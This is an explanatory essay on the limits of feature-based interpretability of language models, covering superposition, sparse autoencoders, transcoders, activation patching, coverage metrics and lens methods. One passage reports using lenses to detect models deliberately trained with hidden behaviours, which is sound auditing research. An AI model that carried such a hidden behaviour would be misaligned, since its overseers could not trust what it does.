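# How feature-based accounts of language models miss computation

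## Background: describing a language model by its features

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. A large language model has far too many of these numbers to inspect one by one, so researchers look for a smaller set of units, called features, that each stand for a recognisable concept or function, such as the state of Texas or the past tense. For example, they might explain the output "Austin" by saying that a Texas feature was active and raised that word's score.

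Feature-based explanations leave out some of what a language model does, and what they leave out depends on the method used to produce them. Knowing how the model gets from the prompt to its answer helps explain these gaps.

### From prompt to next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic, continues it with "Austin".

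Claude is a transformer, a kind of network that processes its input through a stack of layers. At each token position, the transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. At first the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it.

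The additions come from two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP layers, which alternate. If x is the residual stream at one position, then one round of processing is

x′ = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention heads move information between positions. The Dallas prompt requires them because the model's prediction comes from the last position, which holds the word "is", and the residual stream there initially contains no information about Dallas. Each head has two separable circuits. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") sets the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much the head draws on each position so far. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it adds the copy to the destination. In symbols, the head adds the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ·W·xⱼ to position i, where the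 weights A come from the QK circuit and the fixed matrix W is the OV circuit.

MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Each layer contains many neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. It then scales its own fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. For example, a neuron might respond to Dallas and add a vector associated with Texas. Many recent models multiply two such sums together inside each neuron, but this description otherwise holds.

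After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities, and "Austin" has the highest probability.

### Neurons and superposition

The individual numbers in the residual stream are poor candidates for representing a concept such as Texas. An engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and get a model with identical behaviour, so no single coordinate is special. Neurons are more promising, because an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. In image models, researchers found neurons that responded to curves or to the heads of dogs.

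Other neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cites one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An observer can't tell which of a polysemantic neuron's concepts is present just from the fact that it is active.

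The leading explanation for this was superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A network with more concepts to represent than neurons can give each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and let the combinations overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, in which an active concept also produces a weak signal along the directions of others.

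One of these toy networks had to fit five concepts into two dimensions. If the five directions divide a circle evenly, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a concept active at strength 1 produces a false signal of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A nonlinear step with a threshold just above 0.31 filters out that signal. But if two concepts on either side of a third are active together, the one between them receives about 0.62, which exceeds the threshold. The arrangement therefore works well only when concepts are sparse, so that few are active at once. As this predicts, the network kept only the two most important concepts, at right angles, when trained on dense data, and began to represent more when trained on sparse data.

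The residual stream is under similar pressure. Elhage and colleagues (2021) point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore have about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and those neurons can pass information on only through the stream.

Researchers again disagree about how often neurons mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge a neuron by what it adds to the output as well as by what makes it fire. One of their neurons adds the token "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron arguably has a single function. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated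 concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes an intermediate position, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, challenge the strongest form of the newer view, finding that neurons still mix concepts when weaker activations are counted as well as the strongest ones. The disagreement is partly about what should count as one concept, and it may not have a clean resolution. The methods below were developed under the older view that neurons commonly mix concepts, and they mostly study features learned by a second network instead of neurons.

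### Rewriting activity as features

A feature is a direction or learned unit in a model's activity that researchers take to represent one concept or function. They usually treat an activation (the vector of numbers at some point in the model) as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a number that reflects how strongly its concept is present.

Not everyone accepts the assumption that a vector's direction fixes the concept and its length fixes only the concept's intensity. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) learned a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added to the activations. Under the assumption, changing the strength should not change the task. Hewitt grants that additive methods often work well in practice, but objects to treating them as a theory of how networks represent things.

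A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of such directions from data. Its encoder takes an activation x and assigns each feature a strength f(x), which is zero for most features. Its decoder then adds up the feature directions d in those proportions, plus a constant vector b:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Training penalises both the squared difference between x and this reconstruction and the sum of the feature strengths. The second penalty favours explanations that use few features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The features come without names, so to label one, a researcher reads the passages on which it is active and looks for what they have in common.

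An SAE describes what is in an activation at one point in the model, but not what the next MLP layer does with it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate why the layer's effect is hard to describe. On one sentence, this feature might help activate another feature after the MLP layer. On a different sentence, it might have no such effect, or a feature for English surnames might have the same effect. SAE features tend to spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so no single number gives the strength of the connection between two features.

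Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to get around this problem. A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

z = ReLU(E·x + a)

TC(x) = D·z + c

Here x is the input to the MLP layer, E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, a and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z holds the feature strengths. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where λ sets the penalty for using more features. Each feature has an input direction, which determines when it becomes active, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. An earlier feature's direct effect on a later one at the same position is its strength multiplied by the dot product of its output direction and the later feature's input direction. The strength varies from prompt to prompt, but the dot product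 is fixed once training ends, so it describes the connection across prompts.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) bases its analysis on the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the CLT's imitation of the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, which shortens explanations. The paper's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only about a hundred are typically active at each token position.

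### Reading, tracing and testing

A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, showing which words the activation favours before the model has finished computing. An attribution graph shows how active features influence one another and the output on one prompt. The graph describes a replacement model, a copy of the original with transcoder features in place of its MLP layers. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

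Suppose a Texas feature is active every time a prompt mentions Dallas. The model may be using it to find the capital. Or it may have memorised that "capital" and "Dallas" go with "Austin", in which case the Texas feature contributes nothing to the answer. The correlation between the feature and the prompt is the same in both cases. A graph is better evidence than a correlation, but it describes the replacement model, which may compute the same answer differently. Finding out whether the original model uses the feature requires changing the feature inside that model and seeing whether the answer changes.

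Ablation removes a direction from an activation. If h is the activation and v is a vector of length 1 in the Texas direction, the ablated activation is h − (h·v)v, which has no Texas component and is otherwise unchanged. A swap exchanges one concept's direction for another's. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this by measuring how much of the activation lies along each of the two directions, exchanging the two amounts, and leaving the rest unchanged. An activation with 5 units of Texas and none of California then has 5 units of California and none of Texas.

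Lindsey and colleagues ran tests of this kind on the Dallas prompt, using groups of features. They suppressed features by forcing them to negative values, which is a stronger intervention than ablation. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model output other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento".

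The swap is more persuasive than the ablation. An ablation can spoil an answer just by putting the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, but such damage is unlikely to make the model answer with the capital of California. Still, the swap establishes only that the answer depends on the Texas features, and other things may contribute too. Lindsey and colleagues think the two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. If a swap has no effect, the model may still be representing the concept along a direction that the swap didn't change.

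### What a feature description can leave out

Applying all of these tools to the Dallas prompt would still leave some of the model's computation undescribed. One reason is that a readout can fail to show what an activation contains. For example, a lens applied to an early layer may return a list of unrelated words even though the layer holds information that later layers use.

The model can also use a bypass, which is a computation that doesn't rely on the features a researcher has chosen to watch. For example, a researcher who monitors only the Texas direction would learn nothing about a memorised association from "Dallas" to "Austin", even if the readings along that direction were clear.

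Attribution graphs also have gaps, even along the paths they trace. A graph can show information passing from "Dallas" to "is" through an attention head, but it treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to "Dallas" rather than "Fact". Error nodes represent the part of an MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and the graph shows what these nodes affect but not what produced them. Because the graph contains only active features, it leaves out any feature that the rest of the model suppressed, even when that suppression determined the answer.

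## What it means to cover a computation

Coverage is the share of a model's computation that a description accounts for, and researchers measure it in at least four ways. Variance explained is how closely the description reproduces an activation. Output agreement is how often the model gives the same output when the description replaces the part it describes. Causal effect is how much the output changes when a researcher intervenes on the parts described. Mechanism match is whether the description computes the output from the input the same way the model does.

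A feature can account for almost all of an activation's squared length and none of the model's output. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and its value on some prompt is (10, 1). The rest of the model uses only the second coordinate and outputs it unchanged, so the output is 1. A researcher has found a single feature, which captures the first coordinate exactly. The activation's squared length is 10² + 1² = 101, and the feature accounts for 100 of that, or 99%. But if the researcher replaces the activation with the feature's description of it, (10, 0), the output falls from 1 to 0. Ablating the feature instead leaves (0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

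A feature that captured only the small coordinate would explain 1% of the vector's squared length but account for all of the vector's effect on the output. Replacing the vector with (0, 1) gives the right output, and ablating the feature removes the output entirely.

A rule can match a model's outputs without describing how the model computes them. In the same example, suppose the small coordinate happens to be a tenth of the large one on every prompt the researcher tries. The rule "divide the large coordinate by ten" then predicts every output correctly, although the model doesn't do this division. If the researcher changes the small coordinate to 3 and leaves the large one at 10, the model outputs 3 but the rule still gives 1.

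### Variance explained

Over a dataset, variance explained is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. Real models often have something like the large coordinate. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied unusually large values that appear in a few dimensions and token positions. In the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, which hides their errors elsewhere. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

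unexplained share outside the direction ≈ (reported unexplained share) / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, this correction is a factor of about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Models use the large values in the dominant direction to control where attention heads attend, so a good SAE should reconstruct it. But a score dominated by that direction is a poor measure of how well the SAE reconstructs the rest.

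Experiments on GPT-2 also suggest that the low-variance remainder can matter a great deal. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the highest-variance directions in the model's middle blocks and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Keeping 8 of the 768 dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Even with 256 dimensions and 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was 145. Salfati argues that a direction's importance depends on its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. In the toy example, the output's sensitivity to the large coordinate is zero. Some of the damage in GPT-2 may instead come from errors that compound across blocks, so these figures don't isolate the value of the missing directions. The representations in Anthropic's workspace paper also hold only a small share of activation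 variance, but that alone doesn't show how much they matter.

An SAE can also explain nearly all the variance in an activation even when researchers understand few of its features. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), an SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in an activation from a name-completion task, but the fifteen features the researchers identified as carrying information about names explained only 30.7%. Most of the remainder was spread over hundreds of features they had not interpreted.

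The features an SAE finds may also be the wrong ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

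### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An untrained transformer has learned nothing, so a measure of how well an SAE captures learned computation should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

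- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a similar model that kept the trained matrices for converting tokens to vectors and back
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

To score interpretability, they sampled 100 features from each SAE and had another language model write an explanation of each. That model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the score curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. The gap in interpretability was wider in the smallest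 models, where randomised versions scored relatively low.

The likely reason is that a random network still preserves information about which word it received. One feature from an untrained model responded to the word "papers", which is easy to explain but involves no learned computation, while a feature from the trained model responded to various phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, but features in randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

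These results show that high average scores for interpretability and reconstruction aren't evidence that an SAE has captured learned computation. A third common metric is the share of the model's predictive performance that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. It avoids this problem only because it is meaningless for a random model, which has no performance to preserve. The results don't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that.

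Korznikov and colleagues ran the complementary test. They used a trained language model and restricted parts of the SAE to random or nearly random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 at detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 at making targeted edits. Calling these SAEs "random" is a slight overstatement, because the most lenient restriction let each direction move about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room for real learning.

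Metrics with a known right answer can do better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on records of chess games. Features from its SAEs reconstructed the state of the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a random transformer. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations scored 0.98, so the SAEs captured much, but not all, of the model's information about the board.

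### Agreement with the model's output

We can test whether a description of a computation preserves what the model uses later by substituting the description for the computation. Ameisen and colleagues found that their replacement model for an 18-layer transformer gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which kept easy tokens from inflating the figure.

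A different version of the test always succeeds. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the errors, which are everything the features failed to reconstruct, so the output matches exactly however little the features explain. They address this with completeness and replacement scores, which measure how much influence passes through features instead of errors.

A test can also overstate coverage if it uses only prompts that the model answers correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that supposedly produce some behaviour. Most of them reproduced the model's correct answers much better than its particular wrong answers. Many procedures lead to the same correct answer, but fewer lead to the same mistake, so reproducing a mistake is stronger evidence that a circuit follows the model's procedure.

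### Causal effect under intervention

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt, and measures the change in output. It is tempting to treat that change as the component's contribution. But Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that

measured effect = the component's own effect + interaction with the rest of the model

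Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the model by how strongly it preferred the right name to the wrong one, and took replacement activations from prompts with no repeated name. When they gave one important head its normal activation and used replacement activations everywhere else, the score rose by 2.58. When they replaced only that head's activation and left the rest of the model normal, the score fell by only 0.29. This head ranked first by its own effect, but the interaction of −2.28 moved it to twelfth. Four backup heads fell from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

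Altering the 26-head circuit lowered the score by about 4.75, but altering all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The circuit therefore accounts for about 129% of the effect of all the heads. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is altered, so neither group has a fixed share of the behaviour.

Redundancy causes similar trouble. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, removing only one has no effect, and a search that removes components one at a time will miss both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that circuits are more complete when researchers also search in the opposite direction, by inserting normal activations into a run on an altered prompt.

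### Match of mechanism

Circuits that agree with a network on every possible input can still use different mechanisms. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which six components feed into an XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output always equals its input x₂. One component carries x₂ on its own. Two others carry x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, which combine to give x₂. A circuit containing only the single component and a circuit containing only the pair both match the network on all inputs, but compute x₂ differently.

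Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Olah trained a transcoder on data in which one point, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), made up about 5% of the examples. The transcoder learned a feature that activates on this point and outputs the whole point. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for three.

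On the repeated point, the transcoder's output is nearly right. But a change to one input affects the special feature's contribution to all three outputs, whereas in the original network each output depends only on its own input. This difference appears in the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. When Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians, the special feature disappeared. Olah calls the note very preliminary and doubts that exact matching would be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

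Shabalin and Piotrowski applied this comparison to transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders matched the original MLP's Jacobian less closely than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons did, with a cosine similarity 0.1–0.2 lower. Nearly all the match came from transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons. Since a Jacobian describes only the effects of small input changes, Ameisen and colleagues also compare how the original and its replacement respond to deliberate perturbations.

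### Bounding what was missed

Checking every component by patching often takes too much compute. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, the output's sensitivity to small changes in that activation. The estimate can be close to zero for a component that matters. For example, if an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change may barely affect it, while a larger change would shift its attention to another token.

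Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, reduced these errors and devised a way to bound the ones that remained. They set aside the 1,024 components with the largest estimates and patched random subsets of the others. For each remaining component n, they calculated

effect of n ≈ (average effect of subsets with n) − (average effect of subsets without n)

They then found the smallest effect size they could rule out for every remaining component at a given confidence level, such as 99%.

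The calculation assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its members' individual effects. It also bounds each component separately. If either of two components can compensate for the loss of the other, removing one has no effect, so a bound near zero is correct for each even though removing both would destroy the behaviour. Similarly, a thousand components with individual effects just under 0.01 could have a combined effect of almost 10.

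Some later work improves the individual estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) presents a test that flags unreliable estimates, then corrects only those. The test flagged 7% to 19% of components in three models, and the corrections reduced the median error by 10% to 30%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a few exact results to correct the remaining estimates, but cautions that accurate estimates of individual effects don't imply that a circuit is faithful when researchers intervene on many components together.

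Other methods address combinations directly. Hadad and colleagues use software for verifying neural networks to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full model's over a continuous range of inputs, or of values for the components outside the circuit. They have demonstrated this on vision models, not language models. Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into parts and require that the parts marked as unimportant for an input be removable in any combination with little effect on the output. When they applied this method to a language model with about 67 million parameters, an adversarial search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal drastically changed the output. An adversarial search is a much harder test than random sampling, which is unlikely to find a rare harmful combination.

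### From "these features matter" to "these are what matters"

Researchers who find that a group of features affects an answer may conclude that those features explain it. The argument needs four premises:

1. Changing the features changes the answer.
2. The change reflects how the model normally uses the features, and isn't just damage from the intervention.
3. If anything else contributed to the answer, the search would have found it.
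4. The same is true on prompts that nobody tested.

Experiments can establish the first premise directly. A swap that produces a specific new answer, as when California features led to "Sacramento", is good evidence for the second. Neither kind of result supports the third. If an output is the sum of two components with values 1 and 4, changing the first component will change the output, even though that component supplies only a fifth of it.

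A defender of the argument could test the third premise by removing everything except the chosen features. If the model still gives the same answer, the features are sufficient. But a redundant mechanism elsewhere might also be sufficient, so the defender must also show that the model stops giving that answer when only the chosen features are removed. In GPT-2's name-completion task, the circuit passes the second test more clearly than the first, since altering the 118 heads outside it lowers the score by 1.44. Even if the features passed both tests, the defender would still have to establish the fourth premise, which can be false even within a single task because some circuits reproduce a model's correct answers but not its mistakes.

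## Why word readouts from early layers are noisy

A lens describes an activation in words from the model's own vocabulary, so it needs no dictionary of features and nobody to label them. In early layers, though, the words are mostly noise. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a question that requires the model to identify a planet as Mars and then recall that Mars is red. In later layers, the simplest kind of lens lists "Mars" and "red". Below layer 58, it lists fragments such as "vah" and "valea". (Layer numbers for this model are roughly percentages of its depth.)

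Early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, in which case the noisy list is accurate. Alternatively, they may hold such content in a form the lens can't read, and the list would then wrongly suggest that the content is absent.

### Three lenses

The three main lenses each apply a simple transformation to an activation h and then finish with the model's own last steps:

logit lens: softmax(U·norm(h))

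tuned lens: softmax(U·norm(A·h + b))

J-lens: softmax(U·norm(J·h))

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves the activation unchanged and skips the remaining layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer. Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final probabilities. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

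The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a matrix that researchers measure instead of training. For each prompt, they calculate how a small change to the activation at position t would change the final-layer vector at that position and every later one. J is the average of these effects:

J = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

Anthropic's researchers averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, although ten sequences were enough to outperform the other two lenses. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

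### A change of coordinates defeats the logit lens

The logit lens relies on a concept lying along the same direction at every layer. Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two words. At the final layer, the first coordinate is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome". At an early layer, the activation (0, 1) stands for Paris, but the logit lens gives "Rome" because it uses the final layer's coordinates. The remaining layers rotate every vector a quarter-turn clockwise, so (x, y) becomes (y, −x). Here they do this by adding (1, −1) to the stream, which gives (1, 0), and the model outputs "Paris".

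The logit lens reads (0, 1) directly and gives "Rome". The J-lens gives the correct answer, "Paris", because the Jacobian of a rotation is the rotation itself. A well-trained tuned lens would also give "Paris".

In a real model, an early-layer readout is more likely to produce a meaningless list of words than a sensible wrong answer. The space has thousands of dimensions, so an early-layer direction can easily be almost at right angles to every word's output direction. All the scores are then small, and the top-ranked words are whichever line up best by chance.

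Belrose and colleagues found evidence that real models change coordinates between layers. In Pythia 12B, the way the dimensions of the residual stream vary together differed more between layers that were further apart. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some words. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large Pythia model.

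Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, describe more generally what the logit lens leaves out. A small change v to the stream affects the output directly, by staying in the stream, and indirectly, by altering what later attention and MLP blocks add. If Jₖ is the Jacobian of what the k-th later block adds, then the total first-order effect on the final vector is

(I + Jₙ) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁)·v

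Multiplying this out gives one term for each route the change can take through the blocks. With ten layers remaining, there are 20 blocks and 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. The logit lens keeps only the route that skips every block. Ignoring the other routes matters less near the output, where few blocks remain.

### The tuned lens skips to the answer

The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final output. On the Mars question, it lists "red" from layer 38 onwards, whereas the J-lens lists "color", then "Mars", then "red". Anthropic's workspace paper suggests that early activations contain clues about what kind of word the answer will be, and that the tuned lens then gives the most likely word of that kind. In some layers "Mars" does appear in the tuned lens's list, but below predictions of the output.

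Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, such as planning a rhyme or recognising a misspelt word. The J-lens recovered the most steps on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but substantial on the other four sets. The tuned lens did worst, and it recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

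The J-lens directions also had larger causal effects. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from either other lens.

The tuned lens is still useful for its original purpose, tracking how a prediction develops. It predicts the output better than the other two lenses at every depth, while the J-lens is the worst at this through most of the network. The J-lens's advantages may depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not replicate on a much older and smaller model.

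### Averaging can hide an effect from the J-lens

An activation's effect on the output depends on its context, so J is an average of matrices that may disagree with one another. As a second illustration, take another two-dimensional stream in which the final coordinates are the scores for "film" and "good". In ordinary contexts, the later layers leave both coordinates alone. After a word such as "not", they reverse the sign of the second. If the two kinds of context are equally common, the average Jacobian is

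½·[1 0; 0 1] + ½·[1 0; 0 −1] = [1 0; 0 0]

where a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.

The J-lens maps the activation (2, 5) to (2, 0), so it ranks "film" first and gives "good" a score of zero. But the second coordinate affects the output more than the first in every context, adding either 5 or −5 to the score for "good". If 60% of contexts are ordinary, the J-lens gives (2, 1), which still ranks the words wrongly for those contexts. The logit lens gives (2, 5), which is correct for ordinary contexts.

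Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that this follows a general rule. The strength of J's response to a direction is the product of three factors:

(average size of the effect) × (consistency across later positions) × (consistency across contexts)

Both consistency factors range from 0 to 1. In the 60% example, if the effect is the same at all later positions, the second coordinate has an effect size of 1 but a consistency across contexts of only 0.2. Ostrow and colleagues suggest a prompt that says "today is opposite day" as a case where context changes how a model must process a feature. They also show that in four open models, the average Jacobian can look quite different from the individual Jacobians.

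Averaging over contexts probably cancels more of an effect in early layers, because context has more opportunities to change the effect before it reaches the output. Suppose each later layer independently reverses an effect in 10% of contexts. Each layer then multiplies the average effect by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so about a third of the effect remains after five layers and about a thousandth after 30.

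Several attempts to improve the J-lens suggest that averaging adds noise in practice. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of the Jacobian, mostly effects over short distances, accounts for most of its strength. When they modified the lens to reflect this, it read intermediate concepts better.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each. It then combines the eight averages, using weights that make the lens work well on tasks with known intermediate steps. A cluster that produces incoherent words gets a small or negative weight.

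Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both lenses on models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours. They used each lens to turn the changes in a model's weights into words, and checked how highly it ranked a word that would reveal the behaviour. The J++-lens ranked such a word higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings. The J-lens often promoted the same unrelated words in many layers. This test didn't isolate early layers, and the J++-lens also calculates the Jacobians differently, so the clustering may not explain all of the improvement.

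### The first third of Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's workspace paper divides Sonnet 4.5's layers into three bands: an early one, a long middle one that it calls the workspace, and a short final one that prepares the next token. The division is based partly on comparing J-lens vectors across layers. Each word has one J-lens vector per layer, which is the direction that counts towards that word's score. The similarities among these vectors stay fairly stable within a band and change between bands.

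Four further measurements place the start of the workspace at about layer 38 and its end at about layer 92.

| Measurement | First third | Workspace layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis: how far a few words' scores stand out from the rest | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence: how often the same word stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
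| Effective dimension: how much of the residual stream's space the J-lens vectors fill | Small | Most of it | Slightly larger still |
| Agreement with the model's next token | Near zero for most of it | Rises slowly | Jumps |

Scores in early layers have excess kurtosis near zero, as a bell curve does, so they look much like random draws. A ranked list can hide this, because some word always comes first. If the scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 words were drawn at random from a bell curve, the top word would typically be more than four standard deviations above the average.

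Occupancy estimates how many J-lens vectors are active at once. To measure it, researchers rebuild an activation by adding J-lens vectors until another one would improve the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. Occupancy is near zero in the first third of the model and typically about 25 in the workspace layers.

The three lenses also disagree in early layers. Between layers 0 and 33, no two of them regularly give the same top word, and the J-lens vectors are nearly at right angles to those of the other two lenses. Between layers 38 and 58, the cosine similarity between the J-lens and logit lens vectors rises from near zero to about 0.7, but the two lenses still mostly give different words. These are the layers where the J-lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. The readouts of these two lenses converge between layers 62 and 92, and all three lenses agree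 in the last few layers.

These results show precisely where the noise occurs, but not why. The workspace paper acknowledges that most of these measurements depend on the J-lens and could reflect its limitations. The effective dimension is the clearest case, since it describes the lens's vectors and involves no activations. If those vectors fill only a small part of the space, the lens can't detect anything in the layer that lies outside that part.

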